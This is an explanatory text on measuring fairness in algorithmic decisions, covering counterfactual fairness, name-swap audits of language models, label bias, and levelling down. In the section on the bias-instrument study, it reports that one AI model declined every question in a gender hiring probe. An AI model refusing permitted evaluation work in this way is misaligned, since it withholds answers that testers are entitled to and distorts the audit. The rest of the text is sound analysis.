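Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compare each person with an imagined version of the same person. A decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had they belonged to another group. For a loan applicant, this means:

P(approved, had she been in A | her record) = P(approved, had she been in B | her record)

Changing one entry in her file isn't enough, because her group may have affected other things in it, such as her income. The calculation therefore needs a causal model, a set of equations for how each fact about a person depends on other facts and on unobserved background factors. It has three steps:

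1. Use the person's actual record to estimate her background factors.
2. Change her group in the model.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on her group, including the decision.

Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of group B also tend to prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than members of group A. Suppose a driver's taste for red cars equals her aggressiveness, plus 2 points if she belongs to group B. A driver in B with a taste of 5 has an aggressiveness of 3, and in group A her taste would have been 3. An insurer that sets prices by taste alone overcharges her, even if it never learns her group. An insurer that knows her group can subtract the 2 points and set her price by aggressiveness alone.

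### An example that depends on which effects are legitimate

In the earlier example on credit history, the lender treated both groups alike at each length of history, but 70% of group A and only 40% of group B had long histories. Suppose that belonging to B affects approval only by shortening some people's histories, and that nobody's history would have been shorter in A. Group B's 1,000 applicants then divide as follows:

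| Applicants in B | Actual history | History had they been in A | Chance of approval | Chance had they been in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | Long | Long | 68% | 68% |
| 300 | Short | Long | 28% | 68% |
| 300 | Short | Short | 28% | 28% |

The approval rate for the 300 people in the middle row is 40 percentage points lower, which means 120 fewer approvals and accounts for the whole 12-point gap between the groups.

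Path-specific fairness is a version of counterfactual fairness that allows group membership to affect a decision through some causal paths but not others. Suppose a lender approves fewer members of group B because they have shorter credit histories. If every effect of group membership counts as unfair, the lender fails the test. But suppose the histories are shorter because more members of B choose not to borrow, and we regard this as a legitimate reason for a difference. We then change a person's group while keeping her history the same. Her chance of approval doesn't change, so the lender passes. If the histories are short because banks turned members of B away, we can no longer justify the difference in this way.

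Kusner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the Berkeley admissions figures. If sex affected admission only through applicants' choice of department, they would accept the gap between men's and women's admission rates, because they regard that choice as the applicant's own. Someone who thinks schools steer girls away from certain subjects could accept the same figures and still disagree.

The causal model also contains assumptions that no data can confirm. Suppose instead that the history a person in B would have had in group A were unrelated to her actual history. Of the 600 people in B with short histories, 420 would then have had long ones in A, and 120 of the 400 with long histories would have had short ones. Belonging to B would have changed the prospects of 540 people instead of 300, but the lender's records would be identical. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely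 many sets of equations fit the same data, even experimental data, and say that such models should be provisional.

"Counterfactual Fairness" tested its method by predicting first-year grades for 21,790 US law students. The paper assumed that race and sex had affected entrance scores and grades, but not an unobserved factor it called knowledge. Predictions from estimated knowledge had a typical error of 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a model that used all the available data and 0.894 for one that left out only race and sex. The loss of accuracy was small, but the fairness of the predictions depends on the assumption that race and sex did not affect knowledge.

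Researchers disagree about how much counterfactual fairness adds to demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates across groups. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that every counterfactually fair algorithm has equal selection rates, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm with equal selection rates counterfactually fair. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies that for any system with equal selection rates, one can construct a causal model that fits the data but under which the system is counterfactually unfair. This matters for individuals because equal selection rates can hide opposite effects that cancel out, as earlier examples showed.

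### Whether race can be changed on its own

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this way of detecting discrimination is wrong in principle because it treats race as something we could change while keeping a person or neighbourhood otherwise identical. Her objection would apply even if someone could make that change.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, use religion to explain the problem. Attending Sunday Mass and believing in papal infallibility are part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, though a causal diagram might show them as effects of being Catholic. If all Catholics attended a synagogue on Saturdays instead, it would make little sense to say that "Catholic" still meant the same thing and had the same effects. Similarly, they argue, the fact that maths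 departments attract mostly men is part of the social meaning of being male, so a model can't remove that pattern and assume that sex remains unchanged.

Kohler-Hausmann argues that calling something discrimination is partly a moral judgement. She says it requires an account of what the racial category consists of and a moral theory of what is fair in the setting, and that a causal calculation can't replace either.

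Kusner and colleagues think it is counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat "changing someone's race" as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible even if making them all at once is not. Researchers often study the perception of race instead, for instance by changing the name on a job application. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this as the predominant view in research on causal inference.

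The reply about perception works well when the question is whether a recruiter reacts to a name, but it doesn't help with the credit history example, where the lender may not know anyone's group. Applying the metric there requires imagining how a person's whole financial life would have gone in another group, which is where Kohler-Hausmann's objection is strongest.

Counterfactual fairness can also give the wrong answer when the causal facts are clear. *Fairness and Machine Fairness* describes an internship that requires Spanish. Every student could have taken Spanish classes, but many Hispanic applicants speak it at home. Choosing interns with a language test fails counterfactual fairness because ethnicity affects fluency, even though the test seems fair. In another example from the same source, a law school admits people who passed a pre-law course. Only one of two high schools offered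 the course, and students were assigned to the schools at random. The policy passes because race had no effect on who could take the course, even though half the students could not take it.

### When the constraint leads to a lottery

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) object to the results of building these metrics into decisions. They simulated 100,000 college applicants in two racial groups, one of which had fewer educational opportunities and so lower average test scores. The college knew only each applicant's race and score. Counterfactual fairness required the college to admit every applicant with the same probability.

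The proof starts with the applicant who has the highest chance of admission. The metric requires her chance to equal the average chance of all the people she might have been in the other group. If she might have had any test score there, that average includes everyone in the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if everyone in it has the maximum, so everyone in the other group must have the same chance as she does. The same argument, applied to someone in the other group, shows that everyone in her own group has that chance too.

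The credit history example has a similar result. Under either causal model above, the lender would have to approve people with long and short histories at the same rate, although it could still use information that group membership doesn't affect. An exception is when group membership changes everyone's record by the same amount. If belonging to B shortened every history by exactly three years, the lender could comply by requiring three fewer years of history from B. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects are rare.

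For almost every possible population, given some technical conditions, a policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness or one of several related metrics is provably worse than some available alternative that every decision-maker who values both graduation and diversity would prefer, however they weigh the two. In a simulation of college admissions, the college could have admitted more students from the disadvantaged group and also produced more graduates. A metric meant to protect a group can therefore reduce the number of its members who are admitted, although the alternative wouldn't necessarily make every applicant or every group better off.

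Their conclusion is less damaging to causal metrics than it may appear, partly because they prove a similar result for ordinary equalised odds. The better policies also generally use a different threshold for each racial group, which some people regard as unfair in itself. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) proposes a causal metric that compares outcomes with those in a chosen baseline world, and reports that many of the best policies in the admissions example can satisfy it. The developer has to justify the baseline. The objection is a strong reason not to impose counterfactual fairness as a strict constraint, but developers can still use causal models to find how a gap arises.

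### Swapping names in otherwise identical files

In practice, most testers don't model people's lives and test only how a system responds to a sign of group membership. They change only the name or pronouns on a CV and run both versions through the system. This is now a common way to test language models used in hiring. It takes few resources, needs no outcome labels and works on free text.

Testers should measure the average difference and also count how many decisions change. Suppose a model screens 1,000 CVs, each once under a man's name and once under a woman's. If 60 CVs pass only with the man's name and another 60 pass only with the woman's, the selection rates are equal, but changing the name changes the result for 120 CVs.

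A swap test checks only how a model responds to the signal that the tester changes. A model that marks applicants down for career breaks could disadvantage many women and still pass, because the break appears in both versions of the CV. The same is true of other proxies. Names can also suggest age or social class, so a tester needs many names to be confident that the model is reacting to sex.

### Ten instruments, ten models

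*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, September 2026) compared a name-swap test with nine other bias tests. The study ran all ten tests on the same ten leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, using 268 questions about gender and occupations.

Eight of the ten instruments detected bias. The questions about stereotypes in the other two were so direct that the models nearly always gave neutral answers. The table below shows six of the eight. Positive scores indicate bias in favour of men or towards stereotypes, and negative scores indicate bias in favour of women.

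| Instrument | What the model has to do | Average | Mistral Large | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Write descriptions of people | +0.57 | +0.75 | +0.56 |
| WinoBias | Work out whom a pronoun refers to | +0.27 | +0.83 | +0.18 |
| OpinionQA | Rate opinions about work | +0.19 | +0.13 | +0.15 |
| Discrim-Eval | Decide yes or no on files with swapped names | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
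| Hiring probe | Choose between two equal candidates | −0.37 | 0.00 | −0.83 |
| BiasLab | Agree or disagree with mirrored statements | −0.38 | −0.55 | −0.39 |

The direction of the bias depended on the format of the test. Models tended to follow male stereotypes when they wrote freely or interpreted a pronoun, but favoured women when they had to choose a candidate. In tests of social class, the models chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 hiring decisions. The pattern did not hold for age, as the models favoured younger candidates in the hiring test.

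The average result on Discrim-Eval, the name-swap test, can mislead. Guey and colleagues found large effects on individual questions, but these effects went in opposite directions and cancelled out in the average.

The instruments also disagreed about which models were most biased. Mistral Large scored highest on WinoBias but zero on the hiring probe, where Qwen3-235B was the most biased. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that is 1 if all the rankings are identical and near 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.07. Random rankings would average 0.12.

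One possible reason is that the models were too similar to rank. Guey and colleagues therefore added six older or smaller models. Some instruments then gave more consistent results individually, but they still didn't agree with one another, even on the six weaker models alone. The researchers conclude that the instruments probably measure different things.

The study could have missed weak agreement because each instrument had only 12 to 40 questions. The researchers also rebuilt the instruments themselves instead of running the original code, and they did not test for racial bias. Even so, employers would be unwise to choose between similar models on one bias score. They should test a model in the format they plan to use, because a model that treats names evenly in yes-or-no decisions may not do so when it compares two candidates. They should also count refusals separately, since Claude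 Sonnet 4 declined every question in the gender hiring probe.

### When identical treatment is the wrong target

A swap test assumes that the answer should stay the same when the group changes. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that this assumption is sometimes wrong. One of their questions is about a clothing shop that bans headwear at work. US law generally requires employers to accommodate religious practice, so the shop may object to a job candidate's baseball cap but not to a hijab. A model that treated the two alike would give bad legal advice.

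Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded identical treatment. They then wrote eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. In half the questions the right answer distinguishes between groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. They use two scores:

- Difference awareness is the share of questions requiring a distinction on which the model picks the correct group.
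- Contextual awareness is the number of those correct answers, divided by that number plus the number of times the model draws a distinction where it shouldn't.

A model that always treats groups the same scores 0 on difference awareness. A model that always distinguishes between groups, and picks the correct group whenever there is one, scores 1 on difference awareness but only 0.5 on contextual awareness, because half of its distinctions are unwarranted.

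Of the ten models tested, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o did best on existing fairness benchmarks, with scores of at least 0.95 out of 1, but they rarely scored above 0.75 on the new benchmarks. Instructions to be unbiased usually lowered difference awareness. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation might say, after such an instruction, that neither sex was.

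Four of the eight benchmarks concern facts, such as what the law allows. The other four concern values, including whether employers should make a special effort to recruit from underrepresented groups. People who oppose such efforts would reject the answers that Wang and colleagues count as correct. The researchers acknowledge this and advise users to choose the benchmarks that fit their purpose instead of averaging all eight.

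Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is an easier rule. They asked ten models to decide whether a difference between groups mattered before answering. On the four benchmarks about values, this gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark. However, a prompt that made models draw more distinctions of every kind would also raise that score. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that prompts encouraging distinctions improved difference awareness but worsened contextual awareness, because models also began to treat groups differently where they shouldn't.

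## Outcome labels that already contain discrimination

Equalised odds, predictive parity and calibration all rely on the outcome label, unlike name-swap tests. Label bias occurs when errors in the label, or a poor choice of label, affect some groups more than others. A system that learns from a biased label can discriminate and still pass an audit, because the auditor usually tests it against the same label.

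### A hundred misrecorded borrowers

In the earlier example of label errors, the lender wrongly recorded 100 of group B's 1,000 applicants as bad risks and approved only 20 of those 100. Its records on group A were correct. Such errors could arise if the lender counts borrowers as defaulters once it sends their accounts to debt collectors, and sends accounts sooner in the neighbourhoods where members of B live.

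| Group B | According to the records | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 400 | 500 |
| Good borrowers approved (true positive rate) | 320/400 = 80% | 340/500 = 68% |
| Good borrowers refused | 80 | 160 |
| Bad risks approved (false positive rate) | 120/600 = 20% | 100/500 = 20% |
| Approved applicants who repay | 320/440 = 73% | 340/440 = 77% |
| Selection rate | 44% | 44% |

The lender satisfies equalised odds on the recorded labels, but it actually refuses 32% of good borrowers in B and 20% in A. The same label errors exaggerate the gap in predictive parity. Among approved applicants, 86% in A and about 78% in B repay, so the real gap is about 8 points, but an auditor would report 13.

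The impact ratio is 0.79 in both columns because it doesn't use the label. That makes it a useful warning in this case, but the ratio would also be 0.79 if the records were accurate, so it can't reveal the 100 errors.

A lender that corrects its mistake can look worse when it is judged against biased labels. Suppose the lender finds the misrecorded people and approves the 80 it had refused. It now approves 84% of good borrowers in B, slightly more than in A. But an auditor using the old records would find that it approves 200 of the 600 people in B recorded as bad risks, a false positive rate of 33% against 20% in A. A developer who tried to restore equalised odds on those records would start refusing good borrowers again.

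Researchers have observed a similar effect in experiments where they knew the correct labels. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes tests of software that outlines objects in pictures. The researchers corrupted the labels on a set of celebrity photographs and measured how much the software's accuracy differed between groups. When they raised the corruption from 50% to 75%, the gap measured against the corrupted labels fell from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the gap measured against the correct labels grew from 5.5% to 17.0%.

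Real labels go wrong in at least three ways. Records may misstate an event or omit it, as when a crime never leads to an arrest. A developer may choose an accurate record of the wrong thing, such as the cost of patients' care when the aim is to find the sickest patients. And some outcomes, such as loan repayment, exist only for people the system selected.

### Arrests in place of crimes

Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but both sides in the COMPAS dispute used re-arrest as the label, which depends on the police as well as the defendant. Yeom and Tschantz (2018) warn in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* that if police are more likely to arrest one group for the same crime, a model trained on arrests will probably learn to discriminate, even if the groups reoffend equally often.

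Calibration does not correct for discrimination in the outcome labels. Suppose police catch half of the reoffenders in group A and three-quarters of those in group B, and never arrest anyone who hasn't reoffended. Among people with a score of 0.3, 30% in each group are rearrested, so the score is calibrated against arrests. But 60% of those in A have reoffended, compared with 40% of those in B. A judge who treats everyone with this score alike therefore holds B to a harsher standard.

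In Seattle, the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for White people doing the same, according to research cited in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024).

They also show that giving a model more information can make its predictions of crime worse. Imagine two people with two past arrests each, one from an area where police catch one offence in five and one from an area where they catch one in ten. Their records suggest about 10 offences for the first person and 20 for the second. A model that uses neighbourhood to predict arrests may still rate the first person as higher risk, because police are more likely to catch whatever that person does next. If neighbourhood has little effect on crime, the model would predict crime better without that input. In general,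 a developer should drop an input if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it is correlated positively with one of the label and the true outcome and negatively with the other.

Nobody can observe the second relationship. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues took records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county and simulated who would go on to offend under a range of assumptions. Leaving out neighbourhood improved the predictions if people from heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others with the same age and arrest record, but worsened them if those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The arrest data alone can't show whether to leave neighbourhood out, so a developer also has to know something about local policing.

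### Health care costs in place of illness

A well-known case of a wrong target is commercial software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied the software using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software scored each patient using the previous year's insurance claims, but not race. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the extra-care programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

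The hospital used the score to measure health needs, but the software predicted medical spending. The score was close to calibrated for both races as a prediction of spending. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average spending was $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. An auditor who tested the score only against spending, the label it predicted, would have found little wrong.

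The researchers also had the patients' medical records, so they could compare the score with how ill the patients were. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. This was because Black patients cost about $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

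To estimate the effect on patients, the researchers simulated a correction. When a White patient just above the threshold was healthier than a Black patient just below it, they swapped the two, repeating this until patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The software selected too few Black patients for their level of illness, although someone who compared only selection rates might have thought it favoured them. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so the software selected them at about 1.6 times the White rate. However, they were also sicker on average, with 1.9 chronic conditions against 1.2 for White patients.

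Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models in the same way, changing only the label:

| Label | Black share of the top 3% of scores | Share of all spending that the top 3% account for | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

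The choice of label nearly doubled the Black share, to 26.7%. That is well below the 46.5% from the simulated correction because these models had to predict illness, whereas the correction used patients' actual health. The lower figure is a more realistic guide to what a new label could achieve.

Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% there would have been if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the score would have raised the share of Black patients to 26.9%.

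### What followed the health care study

The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company replaced cost with a label that combined cost and health, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. They planned to include the improvements in a future version of the software.

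Zanger-Tishler and colleagues later used a synthetic version of the hospital data to test what a developer could do about such problems with only the cost label. They trained one model to predict cost from all the available information and another to predict it from current health alone, without past costs or demographic details. The second model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases and selected more Black patients, however many places the programme had.

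*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* proposes a measure called AEquity that helps developers choose between labels. Among patients whom a model rated as high-risk, the measure differed significantly between Black and White patients when the model predicted total cost, but not when it predicted chronic conditions. Developers can also use checklists to examine their choice of label earlier. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes a question for hospital models on whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

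In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) use the case to argue that an audit can certify an unequal policy if it begins after an institution has chosen what to predict. They want auditors to identify who chose the objective and which alternatives those people considered. They attribute the 46.5% to a change of label, but it came from the simulated swap.

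### Outcomes known only for people who were selected

A lender learns whether someone repays only if it makes the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, point out that hiring has the same problem, since only people a manager hired can pass or fail probation. An auditor who calculated a lender's true positive rate from past borrowers alone would get 100% for every group, because every borrower received a loan.

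Missing outcomes also affect the next model. Suppose 100 members of group B with short credit histories apply each year, and 95% of them would repay. The lender has made only ten such loans, and by bad luck two of the borrowers defaulted, so its model estimates that 80% repay. At the earlier figures of $100 earned on a repaid loan and $900 lost on a default, the lender expects to lose $100 per loan and refuses everyone. When it retrains the model a year later, it has no new loans to these applicants to learn from, so it keeps refusing people on whom it would have earned an average of $50 each.

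If a model overestimates how many people in some category will repay, the lender usually corrects the error, because it makes the loans and sees the defaults. An underestimate that leads the lender to reject people can last indefinitely. Such underestimates are more likely for groups that received few loans in the past, because a handful of defaults has a larger effect on the estimate.

The lender could break the cycle by lending to some applicants its model would reject. If it made 50 such loans, about 47 borrowers would repay, and the estimate would rise to about 92%, above the break-even point of 90%. But beforehand, the lender would expect to lose $5,000 on these loans. Wachter and colleagues think banks are very unlikely to make such loans regularly just to collect data, even though random trials may often be the only way to find out whether a system in use satisfies equalised odds.

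### Which metrics detect label bias

Auditors rarely know whether their labels are biased, so a metric that could detect this bias would help. Hinnefeld, Cooman and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, tested whether metrics can do this by adding known biases to data on 129,993 US citizens. Each person had a score for how likely they were to sign up for a state agency's services, and the researchers treated these scores as the truth.

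To create label bias, they labelled White people who scored at least 0.3 as likely to sign up, but Black people only if they scored at least 0.7. The unbiased cut-off was 0.5 for everyone. To create sampling bias, they kept 80% of high-scoring White people and 20% of low-scoring ones, but sampled Black people evenly. They then trained models on data with neither bias, one or both, and calculated six metrics for each, including the impact ratio and the gaps in true and false positive rates.

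In the first experiment, the groups had equal base rates. All six metrics were closest to their fair values for the model trained on unbiased data, and most changed about equally under the two kinds of bias. The exceptions were the gap in false positive rates, which changed more under sampling bias, and the gap in average prediction error, a less common metric, which changed more under label bias.

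The second experiment used the real base rates, which were 54% for White people and 12% for Black people. Every metric showed substantial bias even when the researchers had added none, and most barely changed when they added label bias. For data like these, Hinnefeld and colleagues suggest a metric called normalised mutual information, which measures how much a prediction reveals about someone's race. They suggest it only for detecting sampling bias, and call detecting label bias in this situation "extremely challenging". They also advise against using the impact ratio.

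The results come from one dataset with an unusually large difference in base rates, so metrics may do better where groups are more alike. However, in any dataset, a gap between groups can combine a real difference with bias, and an auditor has no unbiased version of the data for comparison.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured the damage that such tests can miss. They altered the training data for the disadvantaged group in seven datasets but kept the test data unaltered. Some of the resulting gaps in true positive rates, in percentage points, were:

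| What the model predicts, and groups | Original data | Disadvantaged group left out of training | 20% of its good outcomes relabelled as bad | All relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, men and women | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Disease on chest X-rays, men and women | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Good credit risk, over 25 and 25 or under | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| Employment, White people and others | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

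Wrong labels generally did more harm than leaving people out of the data. The effect was largest where the other inputs revealed a person's group, because the model could then learn to apply the biased labels to that group alone. With 20% of the labels wrong, leaving out the disadvantaged group entirely gave a smaller gap in six of eight comparisons, although most of these differences were within the normal variation between runs.

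The study probably understates the problem in one respect, because Ceccon and colleagues had to treat the original labels as correct. Still, it gives developers a reason to check a group's labels before collecting more data about that group.

### Two assumptions about unequal data

When the data can't show whether a gap is real, choosing a metric requires an assumption. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes the qualities a decision ought to depend on, such as an applicant's real reliability (the construct space), from the recorded data, such as her credit file (the observed space).

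The "what you see is what you get" assumption is that the data reflect people's real qualities with very little distortion. The opposing assumption, "we're all equal", is that groups are alike in their real qualities, so any difference in the data comes from how society produced or recorded that data. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) notes that the two assumptions contradict each other whenever the recorded outcomes differ between groups.

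In the loan example, the assumption determines how unfair the same decisions are. The system approves 80% of the people recorded as good borrowers in B and 20% of everyone else, so each misrecorded person lowers the real true positive rate:

| People in B wrongly recorded as bad risks | B's real base rate | B's real true positive rate | Gap from A's 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ("what you see is what you get") | 40% | 80% | 0 points |
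| 100 | 50% | 68% | 12 points |
| 200 ("we're all equal") | 60% | 60% | 20 points |

*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) argues that many disputes about metrics are really about these assumptions. Someone who trusts the data can choose calibration, which allows approval rates to differ if base rates do, while someone who thinks the groups are equally reliable has a reason to want equal approval rates.

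*Fairness in Ranking* (2021) describes the two assumptions as extreme cases, and in the hospital study both were false. The cost data did not reflect patients' needs, and the groups weren't equally ill. Equal selection rates would have lowered the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to about 12%, whereas the simulated correction raised it to 46.5%. The researchers found a second measure of need. Where such a measure exists, using it is better than relying on either assumption.

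Whether "we're all equal" is true also depends on which quality a decision-maker has in mind. Two groups may be equally honest and careful with money but differ in their ability to repay a loan today because employers pay one group less.

### Bias-preserving and bias-transforming metrics

Wachter and colleagues classify metrics by whether the metric treats the outcome labels as a given. They call a metric "bias preserving" if a perfect classifier, one that reproduces every label without error, always satisfies it, and "bias transforming" otherwise.

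In the example with 100 misrecorded borrowers, a classifier that predicted the records perfectly would approve the 600 people recorded as good borrowers in A and the 400 in B. Measured against the records, it would satisfy equalised odds and predictive parity. But it would refuse the 100 misrecorded good borrowers in B and no good borrowers in A. Its selection rates would also be unequal, with an impact ratio of 0.67.

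Wachter and colleagues applied the test to 20 metrics from a 2018 review and classed 13 as bias preserving, including equalised odds, equal opportunity, predictive parity and calibration. A perfect classifier satisfies two of the 13 only if it can predict perfectly without using the protected characteristic. The bias-transforming metrics include equal selection rates (overall or within strata), counterfactual fairness and Dwork and colleagues' individual fairness.

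The software that predicted A-level grades in England in 2020, when the pandemic prevented exams, illustrates the danger. As its designers intended, it matched each school's grades to its past results, so strong students at historically weak schools received lower grades than they deserved. This disproportionately affected students from ethnic minorities and poorer families.

### The legal argument and objections to it

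Wachter and colleagues argue that EU discrimination law aims to remove the obstacles that hold some groups back (substantive equality) as well as to treat everyone alike (formal equality). They say that if a developer uses a bias-preserving metric to make decisions in a field with a history of unjustified inequality, a claimant could use that history as initial evidence of discrimination. The system's user would then have to justify the practice as necessary. Wachter and colleagues think this would be difficult because a bias-transforming metric would usually achieve the same aim with less harm.

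They therefore recommend bias-transforming metrics for decisions about people in such fields. They accept either kind of metric for testing a system, and for making decisions where the law requires only formal equality or where historical inequality is absent or legally justified.

One objection to Wachter and colleagues' legal conclusion is that it goes further than settled law. They acknowledge that courts have defined specific duties to promote equality in only a few narrow cases. In *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, Weerts, Xenidis and Tarissan (2023) warn that the overlap between fairness metrics and legal ideas of discrimination is often unclear, and they state in their subtitle that the law "is not a decision tree". This is a reason to be cautious about the four-question checklist that Wachter and colleagues offer developers. *Compatibility of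 Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) adopts Wachter and colleagues' division of metrics but concludes that neither the law nor current fairness methods solve the problem of social bias.

A bias-transforming metric can also do harm. Wachter and colleagues accept that equalising approval rates can lead a lender to make loans that members of the disadvantaged group can't repay. They also accept that developers can choose strata that favour themselves, though others can at least inspect that choice if the developer publishes it.

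The division between bias preserving and bias transforming metrics is less clear than the names suggest. Equalised odds compares selection rates among people with the same outcome label, and Wachter and colleagues class it as bias preserving. Comparing selection rates among people with equally long credit histories counts as bias transforming. But if banks shortened group B's histories by refusing to lend to its members, that metric also preserves the effects of discrimination.

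A metric that relies on labels can also expose discrimination if the label is a good one. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the hospital software by testing whether its scores were calibrated for illness. Calibration is bias preserving under the perfect-classifier test, but it revealed a problem that selection rates did not show. A developer who rejected calibration for that reason would have lost the most informative test in that case. A developer who tested calibration only for cost would have approved the software.

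## What happens when a system is tuned to a metric

Once developers have measured a gap with any of the group metrics described so far, they can adjust the system until the gap closes. But a gap can close in several ways, and not all of them help the people the metric is supposed to protect.

### Three ways to enforce a metric

In *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) sort enforcement methods by whether developers apply them before, during or after training.

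Before training, developers can change the data. A common method, called reweighting, gives some records more influence than others, so that group membership and the outcome appear unrelated. Each record's weight is the number of such records there would be if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual number. If the loan system had learned from 1,000 past borrowers in each group, with the base rates from the first section, the weights would be:

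| | Actual records | Records if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 600 | 500 | 0.83 |
| Group A, defaulted | 400 | 500 | 1.25 |
| Group B, repaid | 400 | 500 | 1.25 |
| Group B, defaulted | 600 | 500 | 0.83 |

A repayment in group B now counts for 1.5 times as much as one in group A. In the reweighted data, both groups repay half the time, so the model is less likely to link default with characteristics that are common in B. Reweighting doesn't guarantee that the gap between the groups will be any particular size in the finished system, so developers still have to test the system.

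During training, developers can add the metric to the quantity that the learning procedure minimises. Ordinary training minimises prediction error. Constrained training might instead minimise

prediction error + λ × gap between groups

where λ is a number that the developer picks. If λ is zero, this is ordinary training. As λ rises, the procedure accepts more errors in exchange for a smaller gap.

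After training, developers can set a different threshold for each group without changing the model. This is quick, but the lender has to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision. This method also treats two people with the same score differently because of their group, which discrimination law restricts. The other two methods need group membership only in the training data.

### Reversing decisions at random

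Separate thresholds aren't always enough to achieve equalised odds. Lowering a threshold raises both the true and the false positive rate, so a developer who matches one rate across groups may be unable to match the other. Hardt, Price and Srebro, who defined equalised odds, also proposed making some decisions at random to solve this problem.

Suppose a lender has better data on group A than on group B. It approves 90% of the good borrowers and 10% of the bad risks in A, but 80% and 20% in B. No threshold for B gives results as good as those in A. The lender can still satisfy equalised odds if it reverses one in eight of its decisions about A, chosen at random:

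- Good borrowers approved in A: 90% × 7/8 + 10% × 1/8 = 80%
- Bad risks approved in A: 10% × 7/8 + 90% × 1/8 = 20%

The loan system in the first section had these same rates, and it passed equalised odds exactly. An auditor who saw only those rates couldn't tell whether the lender had treated both groups as well as it could or had deliberately worsened its decisions about one of them.

When the system produces scores, the method is less crude because it randomizes decisions only for borderline applicants. The developer sets two thresholds for a group. The lender approves everyone above the upper threshold, refuses everyone below the lower one, and approves those in between with a fixed probability.

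Weerts and colleagues see several problems with making random decisions for people whose scores fall between two thresholds. Two almost identical people can get different decisions, and it is hard to hold anyone accountable for a decision that has no reason behind it. The model's scores may also be a poor guide to who is borderline, especially for a group with few records. The method doesn't limit the distance between the two thresholds, so in an extreme case everyone in a group could get a random decision.

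### Levelling down

In the example above, the lender closed the gap by refusing more good borrowers in A, which helped nobody in B. Closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other is called levelling down. Philosophers have long used the possibility of levelling down as an objection to the view that equality is valuable in itself.

Levelling down can happen with equal selection rates too. The loan system approves 560 people in A and 440 in B. It could reach equal rates by approving 560 in both groups or only 440 in both. Suppose the lender has no finer scores to go by, so it picks the 120 extra approvals or refusals at random:

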